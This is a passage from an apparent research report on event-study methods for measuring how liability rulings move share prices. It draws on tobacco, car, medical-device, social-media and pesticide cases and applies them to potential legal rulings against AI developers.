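Langer and Lemoine instead estimate the probability of an event from the prices of share options. Some options are nearly worthless unless the share price moves a long way. If such an option would be worth $1 after an adverse ruling and almost nothing otherwise, a price of 40 cents the day before implies that investors see about a 40% chance of an adverse ruling. Using this method, they estimated a 12% chance of the Republican sweep in the 2016 US elections, close to contemporary forecasts. The method works only if the event would move the share price a long way and people actively trade these options, so it would suit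 a ruling that threatened a company's survival better than one that cost it 1% of its value.

### Five companies on one date

Researchers usually reduce noise by studying more companies. In MacKinlay's example of a 2% effect, using five companies instead of one raises the chance of detecting it from 17% to 61%. But that calculation assumes the companies' abnormal returns are independent. This is reasonable for five companies that announce mergers in different months, but not for five AI developers on the day of one ruling, because news about chip supplies or demand for AI could move all five stocks that day regardless of the ruling.

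The insurance pooling formula applies here, with companies in place of policies. If five companies' abnormal returns each have a standard deviation of 2% and the average correlation between them is 0.2, the standard deviation of their average is 1.2%, compared with 0.9% if the returns were independent. The five companies provide about as much information as 2.8 independent ones. A researcher who ignored the correlation would calculate that an average fall of 2% was 2.2 standard deviations and treat it as significant, when it is actually 1.7.

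Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, calculate how often a standard test finds an effect when there is none. The rate should be 5%.

| Companies | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 24% |
| 30 | 5% | 21% | 45% |
| 100 | 5% | 42% | 67% |

Adding companies makes false alarms more frequent, because the test treats each company as independent evidence when their returns are correlated. Even the middle column is realistic, since Kolari and Pynnönen cite an average correlation of 0.04 between US companies in the same industry, after allowing for market-wide movements.

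The usual remedy is to combine the companies into a portfolio and treat it as one share. The researcher measures how much the portfolio's abnormal return varied over the previous year, then checks whether the abnormal return on the day of the ruling was unusual by comparison. The portfolio's past variation reflects the companies' tendency to move together, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the correlation between each pair of companies.

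The portfolio test has drawbacks too. In Kolari and Pynnönen's simulations, it typically detected real effects about 30% less often than tests that corrected for correlation directly. It also averages gains with losses, so the portfolio's value might hardly change if a fair use ruling hurt four developers but helped a fifth that had licensed its data.

Past variation in returns can also be a poor guide to how much they vary on the event day. When the simulated event doubled the variance of returns without changing their average, the portfolio test for 50 companies gave a false alarm 17% of the time. An event can raise the correlation between companies' returns too. *Tests for Abnormal Returns in the Presence of Event-Induced Cross-Sectional Correlation* (2017) finds that tests produce false alarms at close to the intended rate if they estimate this correlation from the event period.

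The choice of benchmark matters more than usual when a ruling affects a whole industry. Suppose the affected companies make up 30% of the market index and the ruling lowers their share prices by 2%. The ruling then lowers the index by 0.6%. If the companies' average beta is 1.2, the market model attributes 0.7 percentage points of their 2% fall to ordinary market movement, so the estimated effect is only 1.3%. Subtracting an industry index would be worse, since it could remove almost the entire effect. A broad index that leaves out the affected companies avoids both problems.

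With only one date, errors in the model also cannot average out. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) re-examines a well-known result about Timothy Geithner's selection as US Treasury Secretary. When the news leaked in November 2008, shares in financial firms with ties to him rose more than shares in those without. But the connected firms had an average beta of 1.43, compared with 0.83 for the others, and the market rose by about 6.9% over the 11 days studied. The difference in beta alone could create a gap of about four percentage points between the two groups' returns.

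Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu then compared the connected firms with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other shares chosen to match their movements before the event. When they drew the mix from all listed companies, the estimated effect was close to zero. They still consider the traditional method reliable for short windows when many events fall on effectively random dates. The day a court publishes a ruling may well be effectively random, but a Supreme Court ruling is only one event, and if markets are turbulent that week, the estimate is not very reliable.

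### Leaks, slow cases and other news

Investors often learn about a decision gradually. A judge's questions at a hearing may reveal which way she is leaning, so prices can move weeks before the opinion appears. The researcher could start the window earlier to capture that movement, but this would also let in more unrelated news. MacKinlay shows that, with 50 companies and daily variation of 2%, the chance of detecting a 1% effect falls from 94% with daily returns to 35% with weekly ones and 12% with monthly ones. For this reason, *Event Studies and the Law* (Romano and Bhagat, 2001) recommends keeping the announcement period as short as possible.

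Statutes are usually harder to study than rulings, because legislators debate them in public for months. *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events* (2022) estimates that investors gave the US tax cuts of 2017 up to a 95% chance of passing 30 days before they passed. At 95%, the final vote would move share prices by only a twentieth of the law's full effect. The paper's simulations also show that noise in the preceding weeks can make a researcher misclassify most companies as winners or losers. A preemption bill that moved slowly through Congress would be hard to study for the same reasons. Litigation that lasts for decades is also difficult, because no single day separates the period before investors understood the liability from the period after.

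Other news on the same day can reverse a result. After the 2006 US congressional elections, a study that measured share prices only until Donald Rumsfeld resigned as defence secretary could have concluded that the Democrats' victory in the House lowered them by more than 2%. Including his resignation could have changed that to a rise of more than 2%. Snowberg and colleagues tracked the probability of a Democratic victory in the House through election night and found no significant effect.

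A share price reflects commercial costs as well as legal ones. Garber and Adams distinguish the direct costs of liability, such as damages and lawyers' fees, from indirect costs such as lost sales. Customers may leave a chatbot company after a trial about a child's death, whatever the court decides about the law. Romano and Bhagat report that companies appear to lose more in market value than they pay in criminal sanctions.

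Competitors' share prices can help separate the effect of a legal ruling from the effect of bad news about the defendant. An adverse ruling on doctrine should lower the value of developers that were not parties to the case, while an embarrassing internal email should mostly hurt the defendant. The comparison is imperfect because competitors may win the defendant's customers, and that gain could hide their legal loss.

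Companies may also have set money aside for ordinary lawsuits. In *Using the event study methodology to measure the social costs of litigation*, Govindaraj, Lee and Tinkelman (2007) studied hundreds of lawsuits against car makers and suggested that the method may be useful only for unexpected events whose potential cost far exceeds those reserves.

### Companies whose shares reveal little

Suppose a ruling costs each of two developers $10 billion. One sells only AI models and is worth $50 billion, so its shares should fall by 20%. The other earns most of its money from advertising and cloud computing and is worth $3 trillion, so its shares should fall by about 0.3%. If the larger company's shares normally vary by 1.5% a day, its value changes by $45 billion on a typical day, and the effect of the ruling can't be distinguished from that variation. An industry portfolio weighted by company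 value would consist mostly of companies like the larger one.

Share price changes can also understate the liability of very exposed companies, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $5 billion suddenly owed $10 billion, the fall in its share price could reflect at most half of the liability.

A private developer has no daily share price. Investors may value it when it raises money, but funding rounds are often months apart, and each new valuation reflects everything that has happened since the last one. If the most exposed developers are private, a portfolio of listed ones will understate what a ruling costs the industry. A researcher could study a listed company that owns part of a private developer, but an owner with a 10% stake bears only a tenth of the loss, and its other businesses further dilute the effect on its share price.

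## What share prices showed in past mass torts

In a mass tort, many people claim injury from the same product or conduct, so news from one case can change what a company expects to pay in thousands of others. Researchers have measured how share prices responded to such news in cases about tobacco, cars and several other products. Tobacco provides the clearest evidence that one company's case can lower its competitors' value.

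### Liggett breaks ranks

American cigarette makers spent four decades fighting every smoker's lawsuit, whatever the cost. Bennett LeBow abandoned that strategy on 13 March 1996, when he settled a class action by smokers. LeBow controlled Brooke Group, the parent of Liggett, which sold about 2% of the country's cigarettes. Two days later he settled with five states that were suing to recover the cost of treating smoking-related illness. Liggett would pay the smokers up to 5% of its pre-tax profit for 25 years, and the five states would share another 2.5%. LeBow also promised to help state attorneys general in their suits against the other companies.

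*Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) tracked the shares of the four listed US cigarette companies. In the two days after the first announcements, Brooke's rivals lost more than $7 billion in market value. Brooke gained $30 million, a rise of nearly 20% after subtracting the market's movement. All four shares fell over the following week, and once prices stabilized, Brooke was up about 10% and its rivals were down about 10%.

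Brooke gained less than half of one percent of what its rivals lost. Investors apparently expected smokers and state governments to collect most of what the rivals lost.

The settlement created no precedent and did not bind the other companies, but it still hurt them. They all had access to similar damaging documents, so their defence of admitting nothing worked only if none of them cooperated with claimants. LeBow had much less to lose than his rivals. Brooke's operating profit in 1995 was $14 million, and 5% of that is $700,000 a year.

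A later settlement suggests that investors reacted to the evidence as well as the willingness to pay. In March 1997 Liggett settled with 22 states, publicly admitted that smoking causes lung cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to hand over documents. Its rivals lost about $12 billion in market value, even though investors already knew that Liggett was willing to settle. Part of that loss may reflect the larger number of states.

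The table gives Dahiya and Yermack's estimates for Philip Morris, RJR Nabisco and Loews (Lorillard's parent) over the three days around each event.

| Date | Event | Average abnormal return | Change in combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 1997 | Liggett settles with 22 states | −6.4% | −$12.0 billion |
| 16 April 1997 | Newspaper reports industry-wide settlement talks | +4.3% | +$6.2 billion |
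| 20 June 1997 | Companies announce a $368.5 billion deal that needs Congress's approval | −2.8% | −$5.2 billion |
| 1 April 1998 | Senate committee backs a harsher bill from John McCain | −7.1% | −$8.1 billion |
| 18 June 1998 | Senate delays the McCain bill | +1.9% | +$2.9 billion |
| 20 November 1998 | Companies settle with 46 states for $206 billion | +2.0% | +$2.8 billion |

The largest payment in the table that took effect, $206 billion, coincided with a small, statistically insignificant rise in share prices. By then investors had expected a settlement for more than a year. If the companies paid that sum in equal instalments over 25 years, its initial value would be about $88 billion at a discount rate of 8%. The $7 billion fall in March 1996 would then imply that the chance of such a payment rose by about eight percentage points, assuming that shareholders expected to bear all of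 it and that no other claims affected the price.

The method has some weaknesses. Dahiya and Yermack subtracted the return on the S&P 500 index instead of fitting a market model, because Brooke's shares traded too thinly for a stable estimate of beta. They measured the ordinary variation in returns before August 1995, when tobacco shares may have been calmer, so some of their results may look more significant than they are. In March 1996 LeBow was also trying to win control of RJR Nabisco's board, which affected RJR's price for reasons unrelated to smokers' claims. The three rivals trailed the market by about 20% from March 1997 to November 1998, but a gap of that size was not statistically significant over such a long period.

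Two jury verdicts in early 1999 provide a simpler comparison because Philip Morris was the only defendant. In February a California jury awarded $51.5 million to a woman with lung cancer, and in March an Oregon jury awarded $81 million to the family of a smoker who had died. The table shows each company's share price change over two days, not adjusted for the market's movement.

| Company | Defendant? | After the California verdict | After the Oregon verdict |
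|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | Yes | −11.0% | −14.6% |
| RJR Nabisco | No | −8.7% | −13.6% |
| Loews | No | −4.7% | −8.2% |
| Brooke Group | No | −2.8% | −7.1% |

RJR fell almost as far as Philip Morris, so investors seem to have treated the verdicts as news about smokers' claims in general. Loews probably fell less because it also owned an insurer and hotels. Philip Morris was worth $75 billion in 1995. Even at that value, a 14.6% fall is about $11 billion, more than 130 times the Oregon award. In April a judge halved the California award.

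### Why tobacco's beta fell

Sloan and colleagues compared tobacco shares with other shares around litigation announcements and also found that bad news lowered tobacco returns. But the industry's market beta was lower after the litigation than before. They estimate that this may have reduced the companies' cost of equity, the return investors require for holding the shares, by at least 2.2%.

Large legal debts would normally have the opposite effect, because a fixed debt makes shares more sensitive to the market. Suppose a business is worth $100 billion and owes claimants a fixed $20 billion, which leaves $80 billion for shareholders. If a falling market cuts the value of the business by 10%, the shareholders' part falls to $70 billion, a loss of 12.5%.

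Each tobacco company's payments depended on how many cigarettes it sold. Sloan and colleagues attribute the lower beta to this shared increase in costs, combined with an industry in which a few large companies set prices. A companion paper, *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004), reports that the payments cost about 40 cents a pack in 1999, while the price of a pack rose by 73 cents. Each large company could raise its price with little fear that the others would undercut it, because all of them faced the same charge. Domestic sales fell from 452 billion cigarettes to 408 billion that year, but revenue rose. *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* also attributes the price increases to the form of the payments and the structure of the market.

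The link from prices to beta is less certain. If companies can pass a cost on to addicted customers, their profits may depend less on the state of the economy, and their shares may move less with the market. But the dot-com boom of the late 1990s could also explain a lower beta. Technology shares came to dominate the market index, so shares in older industries, including tobacco, may have followed the index less closely regardless of the litigation.

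Tobacco shares beat the wider market after the settlement. In the companion paper, Sloan and colleagues calculate that $100 in tobacco shares at the start of 1999 grew to $162 by the end of 2002, while $100 in the S&P 500 fell to $73. The starting date favours tobacco, since its shares had just been through years of bad legal news and the wider market was close to its peak. Sloan and colleagues also acknowledge that tobacco shares might have risen further without the litigation.

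The obligation to pay the states was systematic across the industry, because it raised every major cigarette maker's costs at once. In the financial sense, though, tobacco became less systematic, because its shares moved less with the market. An analyst who used beta, which measures that movement, to track legal risk would have concluded that the industry was becoming safer as it took on $206 billion in payments. Comparing several companies' abnormal returns on the same dates can show whether they share a legal risk, which beta can't do.

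The form of payment would matter for AI developers too. If every developer had to pay authors a royalty each time someone used a model, developers could raise prices together, although customers can give up a chatbot more easily than smokers can give up cigarettes. Damages for books copied years ago, however, are a lump sum. The companion paper argues that tobacco shareholders would have borne the payments if the states had demanded an unexpected lump sum.

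### Suits over many products

Tobacco was an unusual industry, with a few companies, one product and decades of hidden research. *The Market Response to Product Safety Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 1990) covers a broader sample of 29 product liability suits that the Wall Street Journal reported between 1970 and 1985. It also covers regulatory events and a series of events in the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam.

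Share prices fell more when an event involved bodily injury, and more still when it involved a court decision. A decision is usually bigger news than a complaint, which contains only allegations. First reports and long newspaper articles also affected prices strongly. Good news moved prices too, and the final Agent Orange decision led to a dramatic rise.

When a suit named several defendants, each lost less. This finding applies to companies that share liability for the same injuries, and it doesn't show that each company would lose less when a ruling affects them all separately. Six companies that jointly injured one group of people might split a bill of $600 million and pay $100 million each. A ruling on whether an AI model is a product would instead affect each company's liability to its own customers, so each of the six may owe $600 million.

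The averages probably overstate the effects of ordinary suits, because the 29 suits came from a newspaper for investors, which is more likely to report suits that could move share prices. "Court decision" is also a broad category that can include both rulings that change the law for a whole industry and rulings that apply settled law to one company's product.

### Verdicts and filings against car makers

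Studies of car makers include many more routine cases. Garber and Adams collected 64 verdicts against US car makers and 116 in their favour, nearly all from 1985 to 1996, and measured abnormal returns over two trading days. They found no evidence that verdicts typically moved share prices. The company's value rose by an average of $25 million after a loss in court and fell by an average of $48 million after a win. Both changes are in the opposite of the expected direction, and they are tiny compared with the ordinary variation.

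The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The dollar changes after trial losses had a standard deviation of $558 million, so even with 64 verdicts, the average is uncertain by about $137 million in either direction. An average drop of $100 million, more than seven times the average award of $13.4 million, would be consistent with these results.

A few large awards may have mattered more. For awards between about $25 million and $75 million, the estimated loss in company value rose by roughly $20 for each extra dollar awarded. But this pattern depends on four verdicts above $50 million. The share price fell sharply after three of them and rose after the largest.

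The estimated loss was also almost $250 million greater when the company had already told investors about similar pending suits. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the expected direction, since investors learn more from a verdict when many other claimants are waiting. Garber and Adams caution that a verdict in a mass tort over drugs or chemicals might have a profound effect that their car cases would not reveal.

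Investors might learn more from the filing of a lawsuit than from the verdict, because the filing comes much earlier. Prince and Rubin (2002), in *The Effects of Product Liability Litigation on the Value of Firms*, found significant losses in share value when claimants sued car or drug companies, or when news stories appeared that later led to a suit. The losses were about as large as the suits' maximum direct cost, which suggests that some companies' reputations suffered too. Competitors also lost value when a car maker was sued, but they gained when a drug company was sued.

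Govindaraj and colleagues disagreed with Prince and Rubin about cars, finding that only the most extreme and infrequent events had generally significant effects on share prices. They gathered 144 first filings and 465 other events at six car makers from 1985 to 2000. They also re-examined the earlier data from Prince and Rubin, whose car sample had 15 first filings and 29 other events from 1973 to 1995.

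The results for competitors were mixed. Japanese car makers lost value after the first lawsuit against a US company, but US car makers gained value after a lawsuit against a Japanese one. Competitors should have lost value in both cases if investors saw a legal risk common to all car makers, or gained in both if investors expected customers to switch to safer brands. The samples were small, so chance or unrelated news could explain the difference.

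For ordinary car suits, the evidence favours Govindaraj and colleagues. Their sample is about 14 times larger, they could not confirm the earlier study's result using that study's data, and the verdict study also found no average effect. The title of Palmer and Sanders's 2010 paper, *Surprise! Most Blockbuster Jury Awards Are Ignored By The Stock Market*, suggests that they found much the same for very large awards.

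Liability can still be expensive despite that conclusion. The economist Sam Peltzman, commenting on Garber and Adams, argues that most suits cost a company very little and a few cost it an enormous amount. Suppose a new complaint has a 99% chance of costing $5 million and a 1% chance of costing $10 billion. Its expected cost is about $105 million, nearly all of it from the 1% chance of the larger loss. That is about 0.2% of the value of a $50 billion company, too little for an event study to detect. By the time a typical case reaches a verdict, investors usually know that it will not be one of the few very expensive ones.

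In 1985 Peltzman and Gregg Jarrell studied the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker, A. H. Robins, had recalled over health risks. They found that the company's value had fallen by far more than the costs it had disclosed over almost ten years, and concluded that investors had overreacted. Soon afterwards, a huge class action bankrupted the company, and Peltzman writes that investors had in fact underestimated the cost.

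### The social media verdicts of 2026

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety and endangering children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a test case in which a 20-year-old woman blamed the platforms' addictive design for her mental health problems. The jury awarded $6 million. *Meta and Alphabet's Verdict Turns Social Media Tide* (Lee, 2026) compares that award with the $5 billion Meta once paid the Federal Trade Commission.

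Meta's shares fell by 7% on 26 March (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026, *Investors wary as Meta faces potential wave of litigation over platform design*). *Social Media Design Lawsuit Hits Meta, Alphabet Shares*, from the investing site Whalesbook (2026), put the company's value at about $1.4 trillion, so the fall erased roughly $100 billion, more than 250 times what the two juries ordered Meta to pay. Investors were worried about the thousands of similar suits still pending and the possibility that Meta would have to redesign features that keep people scrolling and seeing advertisements.

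Shares in other social media companies fell too. Alphabet, Google's parent, dropped more than 3% on 26 March, according to Whalesbook. Yahoo Finance's *Meta, social media stocks continue slide Friday amid fallout from lawsuit losses* (2026) reports the following changes during trading the next day.

| Company | Found liable that week? | Share price change on 27 March |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, by both juries | Down more than 4% |
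| Alphabet | Yes, in Los Angeles | Down about 2% |
| Reddit | No | Down more than 5% |
| Snap | No | Down more than 3% |

The falls at Reddit and Snap resemble the tobacco pattern but are much weaker evidence. They are raw price changes from news reports, not adjusted for the market's movement. Reddit and Snap are also smaller and more volatile than Meta. If their shares usually vary by 4% a day, falls of 5% and 3% are unremarkable. Meta's 7% fall is harder to dismiss, but the two verdicts came on consecutive days, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from each. Meta's heavy spending on AI had also already unsettled some investors.

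Prices moved differently in October, when Florida's attorney general asked a judge to make Meta switch off endless scrolling for children and limit teenagers to two hours a day. Meta fell by 2.4% that day while Alphabet rose by 0.8%, according to *Meta Stock Falls as Florida Asks a Court to Switch Off Infinite* (Ehsan, 2026). Florida was seeking an order against Meta alone, and it was the only state to have rejected Meta's August settlement, worth up to about $18 billion. We would expect a problem specific to Meta to lower only Meta's share price, but the two companies' price changes could easily differ by that much on a single day for other reasons.

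The Los Angeles jury applied ordinary negligence law to these companies' conduct, so its verdict did not change the law. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). If a California appeals court rules on whether Section 230 allows such claims, its decision could change what other platforms should expect to pay, even if the $6 million award stands.

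### Events that changed a rule

Most of the events in these studies changed investors' estimates without changing any legal rule.

| Event | Did it change a rule? | What investors learned |
|---|---|---|
| Liggett's settlements, 1996 and 1997 | No | A cigarette maker would pay, and would help claimants against the others |
| Senate action on the McCain bill, 1998 | No, but it changed the chance of a new statute | How much Congress might make the companies pay |
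| Settlement with 46 states, 1998 | No, it was a contract | The amount and form of the payments |
| Verdicts against Philip Morris, 1999 | No | What juries might award to smokers |
| Verdicts against car makers, 1985–1996 | No | Usually very little |
| Verdicts against Meta and Google, 2026 | No | Juries might blame a platform's design |

Tobacco shares responded to new facts long before claimants won anything in court. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* examines six periods between 1950 and 1965. Reports linking smoking to cancer in 1950, and a report by Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 1962, lowered the companies' values even though the law had not changed.

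Proposed rules have had mixed effects on share prices. The Senate committee's vote for the McCain bill coincided with an $8.1 billion fall in tobacco companies' market value, but the bill would have raised their payments from $368.5 billion to $516 billion, so investors were reacting to a specific charge for past conduct. After the 1994 elections, Republicans in Congress tried to limit damages in injury suits generally. Peltzman reports that Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found little market response as the effort's chance of success changed, except at a handful of companies that already had large cases pending. A decision like *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) would be a clear change of rule. In that case, the Supreme Court barred state product liability suits over medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review (Cato Institute, 2024).

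Even when researchers can date a new rule exactly, its effect may depend on facts that emerge later. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal law on cigarette warnings did not block claims that companies had concealed what they knew, but claimants still needed evidence of concealment. In 1994, leaked documents showed that the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had known that nicotine was addictive. An event study of the 1992 ruling would miss the effect it had once the documents leaked, and a study of the leak would attribute an effect to the documents that also depended on the ruling.

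## What happened when the liability rule itself changed

A Supreme Court ruling can change the law for a whole industry on a known day, so it should suit an event study better than a jury verdict does. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few such changes, and some of the best evidence comes from lawsuits and new products rather than share prices.

### How often Supreme Court rulings move shares

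*Law on the Market?* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2015) reviewed all 1,363 cases that the Supreme Court decided from its 1999 term to its 2013 term and identified 211 that could plausibly have affected a listed company. For each of these, it measured abnormal returns from the market's opening on the day of the decision to its close on the next trading day. In 79 of the 211 cases (37%, or about five a year), at least one share or fund moved by a statistically significant amount. Of the 118 shares and funds that moved significantly, 55 moved by at least 4%.

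Some of these results are probably false alarms. The 118 were about 17% of the shares and funds tested, so Katz and colleagues tested nearly 700. With a 5% cut-off, about 34 of those would look significant by chance even if no ruling had any effect. Since 118 is well above 34, some rulings do seem to move prices, but the test can't show which ones.

The dollar amounts are less believable. The changes in company value total about $149 billion, and a third of that comes from gains after two rulings in early 2000. Those gains seem far too large for the legal news. Exxon Mobil and Chevron gained $27 billion after the Court struck down some state rules for oil tankers, such as crew training requirements. Three drug companies gained $22.5 billion after the justices split evenly, which left a lower court's decision in place and set no precedent.

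Investors can also misread a ruling at first, so a study that covers only the first few hours of trading can get the direction of its effect wrong. In 2013 the Court held that Myriad Genetics could not patent natural human genes but could patent a synthetic form of DNA. Myriad's shares rose for the first few hours, then fell as traders read the opinion more carefully. After two days they were down more than 20%, adjusted for the market.

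In five of the 79 cases, the Court decided whether federal law blocks state claims over a product. The table shows what Katz and colleagues found.

| Ruling | Effect on companies' liability | Share or fund | Two-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) | Lower | Health care fund | −1.5% |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Lower | Health care fund | −2.6% |
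| *Altria v. Good* (2008) | Higher | Altria | −8.8% |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Higher | Pfizer | +10.0% |
| *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) | Higher | General Motors | −9.2% |

Only Altria and General Motors moved in the expected direction, and GM published its annual results on the second day of the window. Pfizer had agreed to buy Wyeth a few weeks before Wyeth lost, so the ruling should have been bad news for Pfizer's shareholders. But the decision came near the bottom of the 2009 stock market crash, when prices were swinging widely for other reasons. The health care fund is a poor measure of how investors reacted to *Buckman* and *Riegel*, because both rulings concerned medical devices and the fund also held drug companies and insurers.

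*Altria v. Good* is the most convincing of the five. Smokers in Maine accused Altria of falsely advertising that its "light" cigarettes delivered less tar and nicotine, and the Court held that federal law did not block their claim. Altria's shares started falling right after the announcement and kept falling the next day, losing about $2.8 billion in value. But Katz and colleagues list no significant fall at any other tobacco company, although competitors also sold light cigarettes. The result is therefore better evidence of Altria's own exposure than of an industry-wide risk.

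### *Riegel* and new medical devices

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state injury suits over medical devices that had passed premarket approval, the strictest federal review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The case began after a balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart in 1996. The Court based its ruling on a 1976 law that bars states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. The ruling did not protect the many devices that reach the market by a lighter route, in which the maker only has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

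Because *Riegel* protected one group of devices and not the other, researchers can compare the two. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. For each company, type of device and year, they recorded whether the company faced multidistrict litigation and whether it asked the FDA to approve or clear a new product. They compared the protected devices with the riskiest devices from the lighter route, which they defined as a company's device types with more than 1,200 reports of malfunctions, injuries or deaths.

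After 2008, the yearly chance of active litigation over a protected device fell by 3.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 5.5 points). Across all the companies' device types, the yearly chance of litigation was only 0.4%, so a 3-point drop is large even for risky devices.

But a relative fall can also come from more suits over the comparison devices. After 2008, patients filed thousands of suits over metal hip implants and surgical mesh, many of which had reached the market by the lighter route. If patients would have filed those suits anyway, the 3.1 points overstate the effect of *Riegel*. Lawyers also looked for ways around the ruling, such as alleging manufacturing defects instead of design defects.

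In the same study, a company defending a mass of suits over one type of device was roughly 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Competitors that made the same type of device but hadn't been sued also slowed down, by about half as much. The slowdown didn't spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did.

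For devices with premarket approval, litigation before *Riegel* was associated with a 12-percentage-point lower chance of a new application. After the ruling, the estimated effect was close to zero. Galasso and Luo suggest that the suits that survived the ruling were less often about design, so companies had less reason to delay new designs. But the later estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction, so the effect of litigation may not have changed.

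They also use *Riegel* as an instrument, meaning that it changes litigation and supposedly affects new products only through that change. The method essentially divides the ruling's effect on applications by its effect on litigation. It produces an estimate that litigation lowers the chance of an application by 141 percentage points, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

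Multiplying that figure by the 3.1-point fall in litigation shows that the chance of a new application rose by about 4 points for protected devices relative to the comparison group. That is a large increase, given that companies applied in only 11% of the cases studied. The most likely explanation for the impossible estimate is that *Riegel* also encouraged companies that nobody had sued, because they expected fewer suits in future. The method attributes their new products to the small fall in actual litigation, which makes each lawsuit look far more damaging than it was. Anything else that favoured the protected devices after 2008 would inflate the estimate in the same way.

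### *Durnell* and Bayer's shares

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided another preemption case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*. A Missouri jury had awarded damages to John Durnell, who claimed that Monsanto failed to warn him that its weedkiller Roundup could cause cancer. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The majority held that Durnell's claim would impose such a requirement, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed killer* (2026).

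Lieb (2026) reports that the ruling should block thousands of lawsuits. In *Monsanto wins landmark Roundup™ case at U.S. Supreme Court* (2026), Bayer describes the 7–2 decision as holding that federal law preempts failure-to-warn claims when the Environmental Protection Agency has made a definitive determination on a product's safety. Claimants can still try other theories, such as defective design. But Stohr (2026), in *Bayer Gets Mixed Reception at Supreme Court on Roundup Suits*, quotes an analyst who said before the ruling that a win for Bayer would remove the claimants' strongest claim. Bayer had set aside $11.25 billion for as many as 65,000 suits.

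Bayer's shares "spiked" after the decision, according to the German broadcaster DW. Even an exact figure for that rise would not measure the ruling's full value, because investors had been revising their estimates for months. According to RTTNews' *Bayer*, Monsanto asked the Court in April 2025 to take the case, and the federal government supported the request in December. The Court agreed in January 2026 and heard the argument in April.

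Suppose that a win was worth $8 billion to Bayer's shareholders. The probabilities below are invented.

| Event | Chance of a win afterwards | Change in Bayer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the government's brief | 20% | – |
| Government supports review | 40% | +$1.6 billion |
| Court takes the case | 55% | +$1.2 billion |
| Justices sound doubtful at the argument | 50% | −$0.4 billion |
| Court rules for Monsanto | 100% | +$4.0 billion |

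In this example, a study of the decision day alone would capture half of the ruling's value. Adding up the price changes on all four dates would capture $6.4 billion, but also the noise from four windows. The remaining $1.6 billion was already reflected in the share price at the start.

The ruling also applies to other pesticide makers, but most of the existing claims were against Bayer. If the other companies' shares moved little, the reason may be that they had low exposure, not that the legal question was specific to Bayer.

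### Rulings whose cost emerged over decades

The asbestos litigation grew out of a ruling whose effect an event study could hardly have measured. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas for more than 30 years and developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then a fatal cancer. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the federal Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against the insulation manufacturers. The jury had put total damages at about $79,000. The court held that the manufacturers could be strictly liable for failing to warn workers, and that they had a duty to know what an expert in their field would know.

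By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them, according to the research organisation RAND. Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, nine years after *Borel*.

Investors in 1973 had no way to estimate what asbestos claims would eventually cost. Asbestos diseases often appear 20 to 40 years after exposure, so many future claimants did not yet know they were ill. The Fifth Circuit was applying Texas law, and courts in other states still had to decide whether to follow its ruling. Documents showing how much some manufacturers had known about the danger became public only later in the 1970s. Claimants eventually sued thousands of companies that had never made insulation.

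Even a well-informed investor would have discounted costs so far in the future. Suppose a ruling would cost a company $1 billion 20 years later, and investors thought this had a 10% chance of happening. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost today is about $15 million. If the company is worth $500 million, its shares should fall by 3%. If its shares ordinarily vary by 2% a day, that fall is only 1.5 standard deviations, too small to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A window long enough to include the later news would also cover the oil crisis, two recessions and many other events that affected manufacturers.

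The cost of a fair use ruling against AI developers would be easier to estimate than the cost of *Borel*, the asbestos case, because courts could count the works that developers have already copied. Injury claims over chatbots resemble *Borel* in that nobody knows how many there will be.

*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) would be hard to study for another reason. The ruling left smokers free to sue over concealment, but it also held that a 1969 federal law blocked claims that cigarette companies should have put stronger warnings in their later advertising. Because the first holding hurt the companies and the second helped them, even a perfectly measured share price change would show only the net effect. There seems to be no published event study of *Cipollone*, and none of *Wyeth* beyond the doubtful result for Pfizer.

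### Suppliers that left the market

Liability law can also affect companies that supply parts or materials to many others. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break apart inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant.

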